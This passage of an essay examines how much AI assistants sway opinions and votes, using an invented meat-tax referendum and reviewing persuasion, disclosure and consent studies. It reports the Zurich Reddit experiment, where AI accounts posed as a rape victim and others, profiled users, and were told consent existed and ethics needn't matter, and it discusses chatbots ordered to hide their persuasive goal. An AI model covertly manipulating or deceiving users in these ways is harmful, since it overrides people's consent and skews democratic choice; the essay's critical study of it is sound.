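The evidence about beliefs is much thinner, and none of it yet shows that AI is making a population's opinions more alike. In the most direct attempt to test this, Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 real conversations with ChatGPT's models from the WildChat collection, involving 167,000 users over roughly a year. They measured how varied the users' messages were when they touched on morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one.

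Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users. All six of their measures pointed to less variety after the updates, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and aren't sure what caused the drops. The messages also show only what people chose to write about, so someone who stops asking ChatGPT about religion may not have changed her mind about God.

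Qiu and colleagues also cite experiments on people that found that opinions became less varied, though they note that these took place in artificial laboratory settings unlike everyday use of AI. A population can also move together without becoming more alike. If every voter moves two points towards the meat tax, they disagree with each other as much as before. The tax may pass because of the shared shift, so correlated influence can decide a vote without making a society less varied. Mill's concern about losing people who see things differently would need further evidence.

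AI might bring opposing groups closer together. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, placed participants in small networks, where they chose and revised statements on a divisive topic over eight rounds. Networks that were half human and half AI ended up less polarised than all-human networks, with more agreement between neighbours. Gaubert and colleagues describe these findings as preliminary. Less polarisation could mean that people found a sensible compromise, or that the more unusual opinions disappeared, and a pluralist would welcome only the compromise. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) makes a related case that AI help with messages can reduce the separation of people into like-minded groups, which would let more people correct each other.

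An assistant's effect on opinion may also depend on whom its users talk to. In the simulations in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), AI had a larger effect on groups of similar people than on mixed ones, perhaps because even a neutral AI brings in a view that a like-minded group wouldn't otherwise hear. The study offers this as a hypothesis to test on real people. If it holds, a voter whose friends disagree with one another is harder for the assistant to influence than one whose friends all agree with her. An assistant that made a country's voters more alike would also make them easier to influence later.

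## How large is the influence outside the laboratory?

The four views rest on different values, but how strongly their holders object to the assistant in practice also depends on three questions of fact: how much it influences people in ordinary life, whether people can consent to influence they may not notice, and whether benign goals stay benign as a system reaches more people. Whichever view someone held, she would have much less to worry about if she believed that the assistant influenced hardly anyone, that every user had knowingly agreed to its lean, and that the company would never change its aims.

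When researchers pay people to discuss politics with an AI, it changes their minds more than champion debaters do. But a chatbot that slipped political arguments into everyday use for eight weeks hardly changed its users' views.

### Against champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. The team, based largely at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. Three measured agreement with British policy proposals, again from 0 to 100, before and after a chat of about 14 minutes. Participants did not know whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

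The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still did better than every group:

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
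| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. They could also use it to see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they used more facts but did not become significantly more persuasive.

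The gap did close when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6), and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much information it supplies, accurate or not. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were inaccurate.

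This matters for the invented case because someone who asks about supper normally reads only a few lines. An assistant that writes no more than a person would may be no more persuasive than a well-prepared debater, but the debaters still moved people by almost ten points.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. AI can evidently change what people do as well as what they say, though giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice.

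The researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers made its participants a new offer of £1 and found no remaining effect.

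### Before real elections

David Rand and colleagues tested AI persuasion during real campaigns in a study published in *Nature* in 2025, whereas the policies in the earlier experiments were not about to go to a vote. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,000 Americans chatted for about six minutes with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump, as Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports.

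Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points, perhaps because fewer people there had already made up their minds. Rand told AFP that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland switched their stated vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States (Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). He added that voting intentions are not the same as votes. About a third of the American effect remained a month later.

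Newer models are also more persuasive than campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found this in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. But most political advertisements change very few minds, so an AI can be several times as effective and still not change most voters' minds.

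All of these experiments also guaranteed the AI a voter's attention, which a real campaign has to win. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Survey experiments ensure the first step by paying people to take part in the conversation. Simon thinks that step is the hard part. He cites the estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, which is a useful saving but not a dramatic one.

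The company in the case can reach voters without canvassing, because 40 million of them open its app every week. But they open it to ask about supper and may not want to discuss the meat tax.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

A field experiment from November 2026 comes much closer to this situation. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that stealthily argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

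Eight weeks of stealth influence shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's attitudes are spread. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.034 moves someone from the middle of the population to just past 51% of it, and a shift of 0.36 moves them past 64%. On a policy question with two answers, the effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

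Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an overt argument. People in the study were still open to persuasion, as the 21 points show, but the chatbot didn't achieve much by working its arguments into other conversations. The earlier experiments could not separate these two things.

The abstract gives no confidence intervals for the two estimates, which matters most for the smaller one. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations. The true effect of stealth could then be between zero and about 0.12, which is a third of the effect of the overt conversation. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow that range, but even its upper end is far below what a reader of the survey experiments might have expected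 from two months of contact.

How well the result transfers to the case depends on how often the subject comes up. Many people can use a chatbot for eight weeks without mentioning economic policy, which gives it no chance to argue covertly for one, whereas food comes up every evening. But putting lentils above beef isn't an argument for a tax, so its effect on the vote might be smaller than that of Kalla's chatbot, even though people see it more often. Its effect on what they cook could be much larger, since someone who only wants a quick supper has less reason to resist a suggestion than someone with a settled view on economic policy. Attitudes to an economic policy are weak evidence of how large that effect on cooking would be.

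Eight weeks is also short compared with the years that people may use the same assistant. Suppose every eight weeks add another 0.034 standard deviations, and 40% of any accumulated shift survives from one period to the next. The total then levels off at

0.034 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.057.

If none of the effect faded, a year would add about 0.22, more than half the effect of the overt conversation. In the follow-up surveys, people's opinions drifted back fast enough to make the lower figure more plausible, but those people had only brief conversations and no further contact. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

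### When voters ask for the argument

Some people choose to talk to chatbots about politics. Robert Siebelink, a Californian, had a ballot that listed 61 candidates for governor. He uploaded it to Claude and asked which of them fit his values. The chatbot helped him narrow the field to two, according to The New Republic's *Trusting Chatbots With Our Ballots (at the Worst Possible Moment)*. He finished the whole ballot in half an hour.

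In the run-up to the American midterm elections of November 2026, Yale researchers studied about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 36% asked for help choosing a candidate, according to *دراسة أميركية*, a report in the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. When users had shared their political positions, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude did so in 40%. The study did not measure whether these recommendations were accurate or politically biased. Among all American adults, only 8% told the Pew Research Center in October that they had used chatbots for election information.

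An assistant that recommends a candidate based on what a voter has said she wants isn't arguing against her views, and she may choose the candidate she would have picked anyway after a week of reading. But the assistant still has to decide how her wishes apply to the choice. If a voter in the case says she cares about animals and food prices and asks how to vote on the tax, the company's lean could affect which concern the assistant treats as more important. She would also be paying attention to the answer, as she wouldn't be to an aside in a recipe.

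Chatbots' current answers to such questions seem fairly mild. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives preliminary results from 160 users in the last days before the midterms. They put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts with its memory of earlier conversations switched on and then off. With memory on, answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The Yale users probably got so many more recommendations because they had explained their politics in the same conversation and then asked for a choice.

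That slant follows each user's own party, so its effects would largely cancel out in a close vote. The lean towards lentils pushes everyone in the same direction, so it could have a larger net effect even if its effect on each person were much weaker.

### Why elections don't show it

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, concludes that AI's persuasiveness in studies doesn't translate into persuasion in the real world. He accepts that the best models out-persuade the best human persuaders in studies. But every political campaign and intelligence agency in the world has access to this technology and a strong motive to use it. Tadepalli argues that if it worked as well outside the studies, we should be able to see it working, and we can't.

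The midterms seem to support him. Campaigns and their allies spent more than $187 million promoting nearly 300 advertisements made with AI, most of them sponsored by Republicans, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. The Democrats won easily, as many polls had predicted. Foreign operations also struggled to find an audience. Three groups of accounts linked to China got most of their attention on X from within their own circles.

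However, advertisements made with AI don't converse with people, and the survey experiments found that conversation was what persuaded them. The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* reports that conversations in the British experiments of 2025 were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Many of the midterm advertisements also showed scenes too absurd to believe. The advertisements' failure is therefore weak evidence about the influence of an assistant that people trust with their tax forms.

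Campaigns have also begun to hold AI conversations with voters, but not many. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Vector Political, a Democratic firm, sent over 3 million text messages, which led to more than 35,000 conversations with voters, or about 12 for every 1,000 messages. If these conversations worked as well as the ones Rand and colleagues studied in the United States, one voter in 25 would have switched. That would be about 1,400 votes, spread over every race the firm worked on. The change would be too small to notice in the national results, even though the laboratory effect had transferred in full.

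Larger effects could also be hard to see. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it can't reliably detect a shift of one point. If both parties use equally good chatbots, each may win over some of the other's voters without changing the result. Some attempts may remain secret. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that people who have been targeted have an incentive not to publicise it.

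Tadepalli's argument is strongest against the claim that AI can already persuade whole electorates of anything. A campaign that could have millions of conversations, each as effective as Kalla's overt one, would have every reason to do so. Voters answered so few of Vector's messages that the simplest explanation for the lack of persuasion is that most people don't want to discuss politics with a campaign's chatbot. That explanation fits Kalla's result and Simon's point about attention. We can infer less from it about an assistant that voters already consult every week. Researchers might never think to look for that assistant's effect on opinion, because its operator isn't running a campaign.

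### One point in a close referendum

So far, the assistant in the case has only favoured certain recipes. Suppose the company now wants it to win votes for the meat tax. If stealthy arguments have the effect that Kalla found, one in 100 of the tax's 20 million opponents switches sides. That is again 200,000 people, and the tax passes by 50.5% to 49.5%.

The company could instead have the assistant offer an open conversation about the tax. If one opponent in 20 accepts, a million people have the conversation, and a shift of 21 points means that 210,000 of them switch. This strong effect on a few people produces nearly the same result as a weak effect on everybody.

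More generally, if a share *q* of voters starts out opposed and a fraction *s* of them switch, the tax passes when

*q* × (1 − *s*) < 0.5.

This gives the largest opposition the company could overcome:

| What the company does | Opponents who switch | Result from an even start | Largest opposition it could overcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealthy arguments to all opponents | 200,000 | 50.5–49.5 | 50.5% |
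| Open conversation with 1 opponent in 20 | 210,000 | 50.5–49.5 | 50.5% |
| Open conversation with 12 in 1,000, as with Vector's messages | about 50,000 | 50.1–49.9 | 50.1% |
| Open conversation with every opponent | 4.2 million | 60.5–39.5 | 63% |

Very few referendums are close enough for one point to matter. The United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union in 2016 with 51.9% in favour, and nearly four in every 100 Leave voters would have had to switch to reverse the result. But Switzerland's 2014 vote to limit immigration passed with only 50.3%, so it would have failed if one supporter in 100 had voted the other way.

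The calculation for the case assumes that the effects measured in the experiment carry over to the vote. People who volunteer for a study may be easier to persuade than those who don't, and people may tell a researcher that they support a tax and then vote against it. The one in 20 opponents who accept the conversation would also be self-selected. They might be curious and already half persuaded, which would increase the effect, or they might be people such as cattle farmers who want to argue against the tax, which would reduce it.

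The estimate also assumes that the effects last until polling day. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 15% of AI's effect on opinions remained after a typical gap of ten months. If the same share of switched votes lasted, an open conversation ten months before the referendum would gain the company about 31,000 votes instead of 210,000. But a company whose assistant talks to everyone weekly could wait until the last week before the vote.

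Finally, it assumes that nobody pushes back. If the farmers' union could have an equally effective conversation with one in 20 supporters of the tax, it would win 210,000 votes and restore the tie, but it would have trouble finding that many people willing to talk. If the union texted every supporter of the tax and got the same response as Vector, it would win back about 50,000, and the tax would still pass. Warning voters is another option. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which some participants saw a general warning before an AI tried to change their minds, and the warning gave them some protection.

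### What a small effect settles

If Kalla's estimate is roughly right, an assistant can't reverse a country's majority opinion in two months by slipping arguments into everyday help. Such arguments would not overturn 60 per cent opposition to the meat tax, and even open conversations would have to reach most opponents to do so.

Level polls shouldn't reassure the cattle farmer much. Her complaint in the third view was about what the company could do, and the company can choose any row of the table that its users will tolerate. It can also try several wordings of the invitation and keep the one that most opponents accept. A finding that stealth works badly may even encourage a company to argue openly, which would at least let voters know it was happening.

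Defenders of benevolent steering who say the assistant's influence is too small to worry about must accept that its benefits may be small too. The company can't dismiss the farmer's fears on those grounds and also claim credit for saving 400 lives a year. It could reply that people change what they eat more easily than how they vote. That may be true, but then a small effect on votes is no evidence that the assistant has little influence over how people live.

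The size of an influence matters least to someone who judges it only by how it is exerted, because slipping political arguments into a conversation about cholesterol could be manipulation even if the user ignores them. For the pluralist, a one-point effect is small only as long as different assistants push in different directions.

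## Can people consent to influence they do not notice?

The assistant's influence on the meat tax may be slight and fade quickly, but the company may still have needed permission for it. A dentist who whitens a patient's teeth without her permission while she is under anaesthetic has wronged her, even if the change is slight, fades within a month and suits her.

Most influence doesn't need permission. The vegetarian aunt doesn't need her guests' consent to bring up processed meat, because they hear what she says and can disagree on the spot. A user who doesn't notice the order of the recipes can't object to it in the moment, so any permission from her would have to come beforehand. Consent therefore seems to matter most for influence that people don't notice, although this is also the hardest kind to consent to.

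### What valid consent requires

Valid consent requires knowledge, freedom to refuse and the ability to withdraw. The knowledge needn't cover every detail. People who join a drug trial often agree not to be told whether they are taking the drug or a sugar pill. They can consent to this because they know it will be one or the other, and why nobody will tell them which. Similarly, a user could agree that her assistant may favour meatless recipes without mentioning it each time. So people can consent to influence they don't notice, as long as they know its aim and methods in advance.

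The company's users probably know much less than that, since its published aims don't explain how the assistant orders a list of recipes. Researchers who make an important change to a drug trial have to ask the patients for consent again, whereas the company can change its assistant overnight without asking users. *Playing with the dials of belief* points out that outsiders can see little of how providers choose an assistant's settings, how often they change them or what the combined effects are. Its example is a well-meant change that makes assistants more soothing in political conversations, which might mute some people's anger about policing while leaving anger about taxes much as it was. Someone who agreed to use the assistant in spring could be talking to one with quite different tendencies by autumn.

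Users may also not be free to refuse. If a user can avoid the lean only by giving up help with her tax forms, she is like a patient whose hospital will set her broken arm only if she joins a trial. A separate switch for the lean would largely solve this, provided she knew the lean existed.

Withdrawal is harder to arrange for AI influence than for a drug trial. A patient who leaves a trial stops taking the drug, and it eventually leaves her body. A user can turn off an AI's slant, but she still has the opinions she formed while it was on, and she may not remember which ones they were.

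### A tool, an argument or a change of values

Users of an AI could agree to very different things. Someone who asks it for a quick supper recipe has agreed to use a tool, and that agreement covers only what the task requires. Similarly, someone who hires a decorator lets him choose the ladder, but not the paint colour.

Someone who asks the assistant for the best case for the meat tax has agreed to let it try to persuade her. She knows the subject and which side she will hear, and she can stop reading. It would be hard to get clearer consent to influence. But her consent doesn't extend to the assistant's views on religion, or to more arguments for the tax the next time she asks about cholesterol.

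She might also ask the assistant to help her care more about animals. People sometimes set out to change their own values, but when they succeed, it is hard to say whether their earlier or later consent counts. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit land and means to give it to the peasants. He signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if his ideals fade and he asks her to. In middle age he does ask, and she has to choose between his earlier wishes and his current ones.

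A user who has come to care about animals through the assistant will probably be glad of the change, but a user of the rival assistant that lists beef first may be equally glad to have come to care about cattle villages. Their approval is weak evidence of consent because the influence helped to produce it, and it also makes them unlikely to withdraw. This is a reason to ask people before their values change, and to ask more than once. Catholic religious orders, for example, make a new member spend at least a year as a novice, free to leave at any time, before she takes temporary vows. When an assistant changes people's values over hundreds of suppers, there is no set point at which anyone asks whether they want to continue.

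### The Zurich experiment

Researchers with a benign aim ran an experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members, without asking the members for consent. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its writer a symbol called a delta. They had already agreed to let others try to persuade them, on topics they chose themselves.

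Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich had an AI post on Reddit without the other users' consent, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that its accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. A second AI model guessed users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts so that the replies could be tailored to them. The instructions for this model, which appear in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that the users had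 given informed consent and told the model that it needn't worry about ethics.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment when it was over, and the moderators told the members in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that revealing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that they later said the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, because malicious actors could already use the same methods to manipulate elections or incite hatred.

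The moderators replied that people don't visit the forum to debate with AI or "to be experimented upon". Their post, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, also objected that the researchers had changed the experiment without a formal ethics review of the change. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on its members. One moderator told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers, especially those who asked first. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands.

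The university's ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and given the researchers non-binding advice to justify it better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the principal investigator but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. It later said that the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher had left the university in September 2024, before the experiment began, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

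The researchers' defence has some merit. American rules for federally funded research, for instance, let an ethics board waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study couldn't practicably go ahead otherwise, and the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. But the bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons that people in a study are providing a service, so researchers have to inform them even of low risks. A simpler objection is that the forum's rules already banned undisclosed AI comments, so the researchers knew that its members, or at least their moderators, would refuse, and they overrode that refusal.

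The defence would also be available to any company with a hidden slant. A scientist may have a good reason for secrecy if the effect would disappear once people knew about it, but such a company could give the same reason. Facebook got into similar trouble in 2014 after it secretly altered people's news feeds to see how this affected their moods, and it later admitted that it had gone about the study the wrong way. The company in the invented case could test two recipe orders on 40 million people every week and describe this as product testing.

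The false identities make the Zurich experiment easier to condemn than the lentils. Someone who awarded a delta to an account posing as a rape victim presumably did so partly because the poster seemed to have lived through what the account described. But suppose the accounts had deceived people only by letting them assume they were human. The members had agreed to hear arguments from other people under certain rules, and the ethicist Dominique Sprumont told Swissinfo that their trust in one another depended on those rules. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether they would now trust that they weren't talking to bots. Even if every poster who got an AI reply had agreed to it in advance, the doubt would have spread to members who never got one.

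### Whether knowing makes a difference

If people can't validly consent because they don't know they are being influenced, the obvious remedy is to tell them. Several experiments have tested whether telling people changes how much an AI influences them.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments on autocomplete, which suggests the next words as someone types. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiments, which were published in *Science Advances*. In one, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in schools. Some wrote unaided, some saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, and others read the AI's arguments as a list before they began. In the other, 1,097 people who had given their opinions weeks earlier wrote about the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified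 organisms or fracking. Some of them learned, either before or after writing, that the suggestions were biased.

In one experiment, people who saw biased autocomplete suggestions from an AI ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a scale from 1 to 5. The suggestions had more effect than a list of arguments, and even the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions shifted. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called it "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) had found a similar shift in views on whether social media is good for society, in an earlier experiment with 1,506 people.

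In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested disclosure in conversations with a chatbot. The chatbot tried to persuade each of 1,500 British adults to support one of 60 policies, on behalf of a campaign for that policy. One group got no disclosure, and another saw a prominent label that said the content was AI-generated. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

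*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* tested a lesson of a few sentences on 3,208 Americans in two experiments. The lesson explained that AI can make honest mistakes, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of fifteen political topics with Grok 4.5. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

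The results, together with those of DiGiuseppe and Robison's earlier experiment, differ a good deal:

| What people learned | What they did with the AI | Effect on the shift in their views |
|---|---|---|
| Its suggestions are biased | Wrote an essay | No reduction, whether they learned it before or after |
| It is an AI | Discussed a policy | No reduction (13.1 points, against 12.6 without a label) |
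| It is an AI, and here are its instructions | Discussed a policy | Cut by half, to 6.3 points |
| AI can be instructed to persuade | Discussed politics | Cut by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%) |
| It is biased against your party | Discussed an economic misconception | Cut by 28% |

A label can have little effect if people already know the information on it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98% to 99% of every group knew that they had talked to an AI, and nearly 30% of the people who hadn't seen a label remembered seeing one. But they hadn't known the chatbot's instructions. People may not need much detail, though. In the literacy experiment with Grok, telling participants which side the AI would take made no significant difference once they had read the general lesson. They may mainly have needed a reminder that someone could be trying to persuade them.

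It is less clear why warnings failed in the essay experiment. One possible reason is that a person warned before a conversation has somebody to argue with, while an essay writer does not. Participants who had seen the chatbot's instructions reported more counterarguing, and those whom DiGiuseppe and Robison warned most strongly wrote and argued more. An essay writer may also not experience the suggested words as anyone's attempt to persuade her. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their attitudes to match what they have written, infer their attitudes from it, or find that the suggested side comes to mind more easily. The last explanation best fits the people who accepted no suggestions. Knowing that the tool is biased wouldn't obviously prevent any of these effects.

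The wording of the warnings may also have mattered. Science News compares one of the essay warnings to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which most users have learned to ignore. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, found in a medical setting that people followed incorrect AI advice less often when a message stressed how often the AI was wrong rather than how often it was right. The essay experiment could also have missed a modest reduction, because its 1,097 participants were spread over four topics and several groups.

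The lentil example seems closer to autocomplete than to a debate. A user scrolling through recipes isn't arguing with anyone, so a notice about the assistant's aims might have little effect on what she cooks. The notice would also have to work every week, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that people may get used to such notices. Their disclosure was true because the researchers wrote the instructions themselves, but a company could make its intentions sound better than they are.

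### Less persuasion isn't the same as more consent

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result suggests that about half of the chatbot's effect depended on people not knowing what the campaign was doing. The half that remained after disclosure is easier to defend, because the people it moved had at least read the instructions. Those who saw the disclosure also stayed in the conversation, writing slightly more messages than those who didn't, although everyone had to complete two rounds before leaving.

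But people who resist an AI may be rejecting good arguments along with bad ones. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot was correcting mistaken beliefs, and among people who had held one strongly, 34.4% of those given no warning completely changed their minds, compared with 22.1% of those given the strongest warning. A patient who refuses a useful operation because a leaflet frightened her hasn't made a better decision than one who accepts it. The literacy lesson looks better in this respect because it didn't significantly reduce trust in AI in general, but the experiments didn't test whether it helped people tell good arguments from bad ones.

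Telling people about the influence afterwards seems even less likely to restore their freedom to choose. In the essay experiment, people who learned about the bias after they finished writing kept their new attitudes. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. By contrast, correcting an AI's specific false claims undid its effect in the conspiracy-theory experiments by Costello and colleagues. A user who withdraws her consent may therefore need someone to go through what the assistant told her and what it left out, which would be a large job after three years of advice about suppers.

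### The neighbour who said no

Suppose the company explains the lean to every user, offers a switch for it, and asks whether the assistant may slip in arguments for the meat tax when the subject comes up. Three-quarters of the voters agree to both the lean and the arguments, and the assistant stays neutral with everyone else. Each group is evenly divided on the tax. If one in 100 of the 15 million opponents who agreed then switches sides, as in Kalla's field experiment, 150,000 votes move and the tax passes by 20.15 million to 19.85 million. The 10 million people who refused have to pay it too. Naaman made a similar point about American elections, telling Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania can be enough to flip the outcome.

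Something similar happens whenever anybody persuades a voter. If the cattle farmer's neighbour votes for the tax because his sister talked him into it, the farmer has to pay, even though she had no say in what his sister told him. She shouldn't have a say, because a right to veto other people's conversations would give her much more control over her neighbour's mind than the company has. So we can't require the consent of everyone affected for each act of persuasion.

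Even so, the farmer can reasonably want a say in the rules. Citizens don't approve each other's arguments, but through their parliaments they limit campaign spending and require secret ballots. They might decide in the same way whether an assistant used by the whole electorate may favor one side at all.

### Could the public agree on everyone's behalf?

Medicine has a precedent for using a public process when individual consent is impossible. Doctors who want to test a treatment for cardiac arrest can't ask unconscious patients for consent. Since 1996, American rules have allowed some of these trials to go ahead without it if the researchers first consult representatives of the community and announce their plans publicly. Some trials have offered bracelets to people who want to opt out. The philosopher Sissela Bok suggested in *Lying* (1978) that the public can approve a kind of deception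 in advance. Drivers can't tell which cars are unmarked police cars, but they can openly debate whether the police should use them. An electorate could likewise approve a type of influence in advance, even if people don't notice each instance of it.

Who spoke for the public would matter a great deal. The moderators of r/changemyview are volunteers whom its 3.8 million members didn't elect. They were well placed to refuse the experiment because they enforce the rules under which people join. It is less clear that they could have accepted it on the members' behalf. A school secretary can turn away a stranger who wants to photograph the children, but she needs the parents' permission to let him in. A body that allowed the assistant's lean would likewise need a stronger mandate than one that only blocked it.

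Even a vote of all citizens wouldn't mean that everyone had consented. The farmer may lose the vote and still dislike every recipe. The vote provides something closer to authorisation, which would answer a complaint about domination because she could no longer say that nobody had asked the country.

Some surveys suggest what kinds of influence people might approve of. *Do Europeans Like Nudges?* (2016), by Lucia Reisch and Cass Sunstein, found that majorities in most of the six countries studied supported having supermarkets display healthy food prominently, which is close to putting lentils first. Support was much weaker for subliminal cinema advertisements against smoking and overeating, even though their aim was just as benign. A weekly meat-free day in public canteens was far more popular in Italy than in Denmark. So people seem to care about the method as well as the goal, and to disagree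 more when the goal is contested. But the survey was about governments, shops and canteens, and people may feel differently about an assistant that knows them well.

What people accept also depends on how much they know. Although the chatbot was identical, participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment who read the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable, and supported stronger penalties for it, than those who saw only the AI label. Users would probably respond more warmly if the company asked whether they would like healthier suggestions than if it showed them how the assistant produces those suggestions, but the company would learn much about their consent only in the second case.

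### Asking people the assistant has already influenced

A more basic objection to a vote is that if everyone has been using the assistant for years, it may have partly shaped their answer. Schools, newspapers and relatives influence every electorate, so nobody can insist on voters who have never been influenced. But here the company asking for permission has itself helped shape the answer.

The country could vote before the lean begins, which would avoid the problem, but a lean that came from training may be years old before anyone notices it. Another option is to require more than a simple majority. Suppose a share *v* of voters would permit the lean without any influence from the assistant, and the assistant persuades a fraction *s* of the others. The share voting yes is then

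*v* + *s* × (1 − *v*).

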